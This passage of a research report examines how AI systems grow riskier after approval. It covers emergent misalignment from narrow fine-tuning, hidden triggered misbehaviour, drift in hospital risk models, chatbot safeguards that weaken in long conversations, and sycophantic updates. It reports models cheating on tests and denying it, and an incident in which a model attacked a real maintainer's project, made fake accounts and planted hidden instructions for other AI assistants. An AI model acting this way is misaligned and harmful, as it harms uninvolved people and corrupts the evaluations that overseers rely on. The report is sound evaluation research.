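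The controls help narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two models that did not misbehave in the tests. The researchers trained one on the same requests with secure code, and the other on examples in which users explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching. Models trained on only 500 different insecure examples showed little of the effect.

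Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, which they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused them much more often but scored worse on several measures of misalignment. A tester who counted only refusals would have rated the insecure-code model safer.

### How well the finding has held up

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The incorrect answers caused broad misbehaviour in every field, and the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones.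 The effect also appeared when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

The effect of fine-tuning on insecure code is much less consistent outside OpenAI's models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with two training runs each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on their test. This is partly unsurprising, since a model that gives reckless medical advice will do badly on questions about human safety.

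The broadest recent comparison is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight open models and 13 datasets. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, leaves out test questions from the same field as the training data, and checks whether the model has simply become less competent. For each behaviour b, the score is

Δ_b = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

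where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 60% to 77%, for example, uses up 17 of the remaining 40 points and scores 0.425.

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, had the lowest scores, but that isn't enough to conclude that developers have fixed the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, so the LoRA add-on may have had less effect on it. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079, but it scored 0.425 for deception. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

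Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the eight models has more than 70 billion weights. After fine-tuning on insecure code, those models averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding of no consistent effect in smaller models. The same models nevertheless became measurably more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A provider that relies on one overall score could easily approve a model that has become much more deceptive.

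A good safety result before fine-tuning offers little reassurance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models that differed in how their early training data portrayed AI. All four, including the best behaved, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, though they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

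None of these experiments used the strongest commercial models of 2026. They show that a model that passed a safety test can fail it after fine-tuning, but nobody should assume a particular failure rate for a model that hasn't been tested in the same way.

### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text, including villains. In their view, training on bad advice strengthens a villainous persona, because such a character is likely to give bad advice, and the model then also picks up the persona's other behaviour. They found an internal feature that was active in toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona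 Features*, found similar features in four open models and could use them to bring misaligned models' rates of misbehaviour back to nearly normal.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. An internal correction derived from one misaligned model even worsened another that had been trained on different data.

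Both accounts may be partly right, since a persona could become active mainly on questions that resemble the training data. But Li's result is more immediately useful to a provider because it suggests choosing test questions based on what the customer trained on, instead of giving every fine-tuned model the same list.

### Cheap repairs, and what they leave behind

There is evidence that the damage can be easy to avoid or reverse. After damaging GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5%. They could also detect the problem early, because the toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary test still gave a score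 of 0%.

Schreiber and Goldstein avoided much of the misalignment by stopping training sooner. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across the affected runs, stopping in time preserved an average of 93% of task performance. Customers of closed services often can't choose a stopping point, so the researchers also trained GPT-4o in much smaller steps, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance. Neither method works in every case. With the medical data, misalignment appeared so early that no stopping point both avoided it and kept 90% of what the model was supposed to learn.

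The more serious doubt is whether "reversed" misalignment is gone or only absent from answers to the standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format answers as Python code, which resembled the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

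Fine-tuning the damaged model on harmless examples afterwards worked better than mixing harmless examples into the bad data. After 10,000 harmless examples, the damaged GPT-4o misbehaved in only 0.41% of answers under the coding instruction, but this was still ten times its rate without the instruction. A tester who happened to use that instruction would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

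*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also casts doubt on fast repairs. Response length accounted for most of an early result in which a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost instantly. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that even stopping training early removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. Repairs are worth making because they lower the rate of bad answers, but passing a standard test afterwards is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

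### What fine-tuning services check

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences, namely filtering the training data, evaluating the finished model and moderating its use.

Microsoft's instructions for fine-tuning OpenAI models on its Azure cloud describe automatic screening of the training data. If the screening detects harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the type of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence. Insecure code and subtly wrong tax advice fit none of these types. Screening tools have also missed plainly harmful material. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests and their answers through three moderation tools in 2023, each tool flagged between 4% and 27% of them, whether it was checking requests or answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so better screening was possible. But even a perfect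 filter for harmful content would not have helped with Alpaca, because that dataset is harmless.

Sometimes even a careful human reader would find nothing wrong with the training data. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on research in which models picked up violent tendencies from text generated by another model, although the text never mentioned violence. Many businesses use AI-generated training data, so this risk may not be unusual. Screening also requires the provider to inspect data that the customer may consider confidential.

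Testing the finished model avoids most of these problems, because the cause of a change no longer matters. Azure evaluates the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. This is the most valuable of the checks, but it can only find behavior that its questions bring out. A test made of harmful requests would miss much of what Betley's models did, and a standard list of innocent questions would miss Dubiński's fishing trip example.

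A finished-model test can also reject good models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer training a model to plan data analyses complains that the model failed the safety test with the same dataset and settings that had passed before. According to the reply, OpenAI has rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. The cause isn't clear, but the result evidently depends on the state of the test as well as the model. Providers should record which version of the test each model passed.

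Monitoring is meant to catch problems that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company applies. Monitoring covers real questions, including ones that no tester thought of. However, it detects a bad answer only after the model has produced it, and a filter for violence or hate is unlikely to distinguish confident but wrong medical advice from good advice.

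Researchers have also shown that a determined customer can get past both screening and testing, so a provider can't treat passing either as proof of good faith.

### A harmless customer who weakens safeguards by accident

In another forum thread, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a customer describes running every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool before training. The fine-tuned model still occasionally produced discriminatory or violent text, and the customer worried about losing the account. The customer suspected that the tool had missed some abusive material. That is plausible, but Qi's results suggest that the model could have produced such text even if the data had been clean.

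As with Tarn Security, a stricter background check would have found nothing wrong. But a provider that runs the fine-tuning service can see every fine-tuning job itself, whereas it relies on Tarn to report new clients or a new owner. A re-trigger rule can therefore be automatic, with every job leading to a new test before deployment.

That test should compare the model with the version it started from, using the same questions. These should include harmful requests, innocent questions and some prompts in the format of the customer's training data. If the model has got worse, the provider can suggest taking smaller training steps, stopping earlier or adding refusal examples. The customer would probably welcome this, since they never wanted the model to get worse.

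### A series of small retrainings

Microsoft explains in its Azure instructions that customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. A shop might update its assistant every month with recent conversations. Suppose the provider accepts any new version whose rate of harmful answers is no more than two percentage points above the previous version's. After ten updates, the rate could have risen by 20 points without any version failing the test. Comparing each version with the original approved model would prevent this, although the general difficulty of adding up small changes would remain.

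Screening only the newest dataset has a similar flaw. In Dubiński's repair experiment, the last dataset contained only harmless conversations, and the remaining misbehaviour came from the dataset before it. A provider would need to record all the data a model was trained on, and use both old and new datasets when choosing test prompts.

The evidence on long series of fine-tuning rounds is indirect, because most experiments involve only one or two. *An Emergent Mirage* comes closest, with repeated cycles of damage and repair. If models can go back and forth like that, the March version passing its safety test is a weak reason to skip testing the April version.

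### Downloadable weights

All of these checks depend on the provider running the training and hosting the result. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and fine-tune them privately. The developer doesn't see the data, can't test the new version, has no traffic to monitor, and can't withdraw the copies. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that if people can keep training a released model, "there's no constraint that stops them from undoing a lot of that alignment".

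A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues attacked Llama-2 using ten harmful examples and five updates to the weights. That is far below the compute threshold at which EU rules would treat the person modifying a model as a new provider.

The developer's last real opportunity to account for fine-tuning is before it publishes the model. It can fine-tune the model on both harmless and harmful data, and base the release decision on how the worst resulting version behaves. A company that later builds a product on someone else's modified version can still test it, and a cloud service that hosts that version can monitor its use. But a person who runs the model on a private computer needs nobody's approval, so a provider has no approval to reopen.

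## How does a deployment become riskier after it goes live?

A deployed system can become riskier even if nobody retrains it. The patients or applicants it assesses may change, the public may start using it for something new, the provider may replace the model, or the deployer may connect it to more tools. Hospitals have some of the best evidence, because they usually find out later whether a prediction came true.

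### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, to look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

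Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Time relative to first Covid-19 patient | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
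| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were no longer there. That helps explain why a larger share of the remaining patients had alerts, but it can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before to three weeks after.

It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The paper explains that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In 2019 a feverish patient might well have had a bacterial infection, whereas in April 2020 the cause was often a virus. Wong and colleagues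 did not test the alerts' accuracy, but they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. Either way, the alert no longer served the purpose the hospital had adopted it for.

The nurses quickly noticed the rise in alerts. Alert numbers stayed almost flat through the second week after the first Covid-19 patient and jumped in the third, so an automatic count would hardly have caught the rise sooner. Michigan also had a clinical AI committee that could switch the system off. Many hospitals are less prepared. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

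### Slower and less visible decline

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients on their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula and compared them with patients' actual outcomes. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This added about 18,288 false positives, or patients wrongly marked as high-risk.

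The formula had not become much worse at finding the right people, though. The share of flagged patients who turn out to be ill depends on three quantities:

correct flags = (share of ill patients flagged × share of all patients who fall ill) / share of all patients flagged.

The score always flagged 10% of all veterans, and in both the first and last years it caught about 48% of those who later went into hospital or died. But the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. From these figures, about 18% of flagged veterans would be expected to go into hospital or die in the first year and 14% in the last, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. The decline still mattered because the agency used the high-risk group to judge how well it provided palliative care, and more of that group no longer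 belonged there.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so an agency that checked every year would have seen reassuring results until the pandemic. A rule that reopened the approval when hospital use changed sharply would have been more useful than periodic review.

Other systems deteriorate without any obvious shock. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, even though their models, alert thresholds and intended uses stayed the same.

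The models' calibration usually slipped first. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the event. Kopanitsa measured this with a slope that should equal 1; a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. For a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, barely changed at first, from 0.82 to 0.81, and later fell to 0.78. A hospital that checked only the ranking after six months would probably have approved the model again, even though its risk figures were already misleading.

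Missing and late data, such as a laboratory result still pending when the model ran, were much more strongly associated with poor calibration than were changes in the patients' demographics, which had little to do with it. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but for one of the four systems it took two to eight weeks to learn the correct diagnosis. Kopanitsa's results are associations from a single organisation, so missing data may not be the main problem everywhere.

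*High Time for Pathology AI* describes decline over time as a potential risk, not an inevitable one. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will fail.

### Early recalls of medical devices

Recalls provide broader evidence, but more about the first check than about later change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, which does not require new tests on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

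Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route. Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

A fault found within months of clearance was probably there from the start, although deterioration can also begin that soon, as it did in Kopanitsa's systems. Better testing before approval would likely have prevented some of these recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring such tests or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

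The link between missing validation and recalls is weaker in newer work. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which makers had recalled after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) is consistent with no difference. The two samples must overlap heavily, so the disagreement comes mostly from how the researchers counted recalls and classified evidence.

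Neither study measures drift well. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a model that slowly loses accuracy may never be recalled.

### Chatbots as emotional support

Users can also change what a system is for. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support as well as for search, coding and writing. It also acknowledged that the safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

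Only a small share of users is in this situation, but that is still a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. An estimated 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

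*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how safeguards hold up over longer conversations by having three chatbots talk with 50 simulated patients for up to 20 rounds. In one version, the patient followed a fixed script that slowly became more demanding. In the other, the patient looked for signs of weakness in the chatbot's last answer and pressed on them. The chatbots crossed a boundary at similar rates in both versions, but on average they did so after 9.21 rounds with the script and 4.64 rounds under targeted pressure.

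Most of these failures were promises such as "You will definitely be fine". Such a promise is much less serious than instructions for self-harm, though a frightened person might take it as a medical opinion and not see a doctor. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the answers, and the three chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3) are now old. The exact averages therefore matter less than the finding that a one-question test would have missed failures that appeared later.

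*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) supports this with open models, which gave safe answers 85% to 100% of the time in the first round. Those first-round results did not reliably predict how the models behaved in long conversations. Existing tests of longer conversations commonly stop after three to ten rounds, but a Belgian case the paper cites involved six weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

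Long conversations also make models less accurate, even when nobody is in distress. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one at a time instead of all at once. This reduced the models' accuracy, and their ability to withhold an answer when the suggestions were wrong, by up to 30% on average. After first declining to answer, models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. If a patient keeps proposing a diagnosis, the model's eventual agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

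In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Both statements can be true only if the tests differed, since a rate above 95% cannot rise by 50%. OpenAI does not give the starting rate for the May test, so the 50% improvement could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

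The May update also addresses warning signs spread over several chats. A separate model writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, this improved safe responses by 39% in self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others. This approach is sensible because tests that start each conversation afresh cannot detect signs that span several chats.

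*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff, explains that people change their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model, and recommends continuous monitoring to detect this. A deployer that relies on complaints is likely to notice such changes late, because someone who finds a chatbot comforting has little reason to complain even if its advice is getting worse.

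### A new model under the same name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Users had not asked for the update, but a business whose staff relied on ChatGPT got different advice from a product with the same name.

OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because people often like flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It also acknowledged that people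 were using ChatGPT for personal advice much more than a year earlier. Flattery that would be a nuisance in a coding assistant can be dangerous for someone thinking about stopping their medication.

A model can also change for the better. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version followed the company's guidelines in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But an assessor who tested "GPT-5" in August and another who tested it in October could have correctly reached opposite conclusions. OpenAI also announced in October that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests before release, so earlier approvals had evidently not covered it in that way.

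The model sometimes changes during a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company was testing a system that can send individual messages on sensitive topics to a different model. Users can find out which model is active by asking. Anyone who assesses only the default model will miss how ChatGPT handles the sensitive messages sent to the other one.

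Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API can often choose a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI retires it. Using a dated version gives them time to test a replacement and would have protected them from an update like the one in April, but it would also have kept them on the worse model in October. A customer that stays on a dated version should therefore set a date for testing the newer version, instead of treating the old approval as permanent.

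Tests before release can't cover everything, though more of them would help. In 2026, OpenAI found during limited internal use that a model designed to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access while it wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards.

### More tools, data and permissions

A deployer can also make a system riskier by allowing the same model to do more. Suppose a letting agency has an assistant that answers tenants' questions from a public leaflet. In March, the agency gives it access to tenants' files so that it can tell each tenant when their lease ends, and in June, it allows the assistant to send email.

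Once the assistant has both the email tool and the files, a stranger could submit a repair request with hidden instructions to email somebody's file to an outside address. With only the email tool, the assistant would have nothing private to send, and with only the files, it could reveal private information only to the person in the chat. The agency would find this risk only by testing the two permissions together. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since six tools form 15 pairs and a seventh adds six more.

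New permissions also make existing errors more harmful. If the assistant misunderstands one request in 200 and handles 1,000 a week, about five tenants a week get a wrong answer. If it can also cancel repairs, the same errors could leave those tenants without a plumber. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the added risk, because the error rate is the same.

The agency is well placed to catch this because it grants the permissions and knows when it does so. It could repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool or a data source. But each addition looks minor to the person making it, especially if the assistant has worked well for months.

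Public data from before and after such an addition are rare. The nearest case is a surgical device, and the company that sold it made the change, not the hospitals that used it. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, which says it only distributed the device, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries before then, and has received at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who suffered strokes are suing. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence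 that the AI caused any injury.

Reports rose from roughly three a year before the change to 25 a year after it. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the device became more dangerous. The number of operations could have grown just as fast, or surgeons and lawyers could have started reporting more. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about self-driving cars, where crash counts are a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how far the cars drove. For TruDi, the missing figure is the number of operations before and after the AI was added.

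The FDA's rules make such a comparison more important. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices typically satisfy the FDA by citing older devices that had no AI. The agency can also approve some planned changes in advance. A good safety record from before the AI was added is weak evidence that the device is still safe, because the older version could not make the new kind of mistake.

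### A hiring gap that shrank

Change after approval can also reduce a measured harm. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, finds candidates for employers by having staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists themselves. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the system or deliberately trying to close the gap.

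Over the same period, the share of all candidates who reached a shortlist fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's chances would by itself shrink the gap from 6.5 points to about 3.25, even if women were just as far behind in relative terms. The gap actually fell to 1.3 points, so women did catch up to some extent. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, a woman's chance of being shortlisted was about 69% of a man's in 2017 and 87% in 2022. Auditors often treat a figure below 80%, a benchmark from US employment guidelines, as a warning sign, so they would have flagged the 2017 result but not the 2022 one.

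It remains unclear whether the treatment of women became fairer. Galdón-Clavell thinks applications may have grown faster than vacancies, which could also have changed who got through. The data don't cover candidates' skills or experience, and gender is missing from 24% of the records. TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches candidates, even to the agency.

An audit's choice of measure can mislead as much as its date. Over the five years, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, 9.00% of women reached a shortlist, compared with 11.87% of men. The women's rate was about 76% of the men's, below the 80% benchmark. An audit that looked only at total hires would have missed this in any year.

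The agency could have published the shortlisting rates for men and women every year from its own records. Those rates would have shown that a woman's chance of reaching a shortlist fell from roughly 15% to 8%, a drop that the shrinking gap hides.

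## How far can a stricter first check make up for later change?

Although many of the failures described so far came after approval, first checks are still worth improving because they can do several things that later checks can't. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it has to rely on whatever it learned beforehand. The University of Michigan, by contrast, could pause its sepsis alerts when the pandemic made them less useful.

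### What a first check does well

A first check can deter people from applying. Applicants to Anthropic's cyber programme have to identify themselves, which would help investigators trace any later misuse. Some criminals will therefore go elsewhere, and because they never apply, the provider's records will understate how much the check achieved.

The provider can also check applicants against sanctions lists and accounts it has already banned. Turning away a known criminal prevents all the harm that person would have done with the access, whereas a provider that relies on monitoring can't act until it sees suspicious activity. This matters most for tools that could damage something like a power grid, because even one successful attack may cause unacceptable harm.

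Providers also have the most leverage before they grant access. An applicant will usually answer awkward questions, but an established customer can delay, and the provider's own sales staff may take the customer's side. The check is also cheap. For example, a $900 check costs $300 a year if access lasts three years. It also doesn't require anyone to read the customer's prompts.

Developers who publish a model's weights get only the first check. They can prepare by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute examined this safeguard in downloadable protein models and found that it was effective but might not survive fine-tuning.

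### How drift can outweigh bad applicants

Suppose approved customers turn high-risk at a steady 2% a year and the provider removes none of them. After three years, 5.8% of those who started out honest have turned. If the first check also let through a share b of bad applicants, the total high-risk share is

1 − (1 − b)e^(−rt),

where r is the yearly rate of turning and t is the number of years. A check that lets through 1% bad applicants leaves 6.8% of customers high-risk after three years. A check ten times better, which lets through 0.1%, leaves 5.9%. Halving the rate at which customers turn would leave 3.9%, even with the weaker check.

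These rates are illustrative, and other plausible rates reverse the result.

| Situation | High-risk share with the weaker check | With a check ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% bad applicants let through, 2% turn a year, three years of access | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| The same, but only 0.2% turn a year | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| The same as the first row, but one month of access | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| The same as the first row, but 10% bad applicants let through | 15.2% | 6.8% |

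A better first check therefore helps most when customers rarely drift, when many applicants are bad, or when access lasts only a short time. As a rough rule, bad applicants outnumber drifted customers while b is larger than r × t. With 1% bad applicants and 2% drift a year, this holds for the first six months.

The three-year totals also understate the value of the first check, because bad applicants are high-risk from the first day, while other customers become high-risk gradually. Among 1,000 customers, the weaker check leads to about 117 customer-years of high-risk access over the three years, and the better check to about 91. The better check therefore reduces high-risk access by more than a fifth, while it reduces the number of customers who are high-risk at the end by an eighth.

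Bad applicants may also do more damage. Someone who lied to get access for an attack is probably more dangerous than a firm like Tarn Security that started working for clients. If each bad applicant does ten times as much harm as a customer whose use drifted, the 1% do more total harm than the 5.8%. A provider deciding where to spend its money needs to estimate how much harm each group does as well as how large it is.

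### What tests before release miss

For a model, a stricter first check means more testing before release. Tests can miss existing faults, and more tests of the same kind may miss them too.

Test conditions are often unrealistic. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and AISI showed in 2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when the limit is raised. A customer with a large budget may therefore get the model to solve harder tasks than its assessors did.

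People also get better at using and abusing a model. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way to generate jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. The tests a model passed in January would not have included it.

Some models also cheat on tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. A score obtained by cheating is poor evidence of the skill the testers wanted to measure, and asking the model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much.

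### An attack during a test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, a week after AISI published its findings on cheating. AISI had been testing whether models, including Claude Mythos 5, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off.

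In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target is expected to install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

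Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, the software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

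With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded, and was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

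A pre-release test made up of questions about right and wrong would therefore have made Mythos 5 look better than it was. Assessors need to watch what a model does during long tasks. This is slower and more expensive and, as AISI discovered, can be dangerous if the test environment isn't properly sealed.

### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges. They ran each challenge several times to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and recorded the reasons it gave when it did not try.

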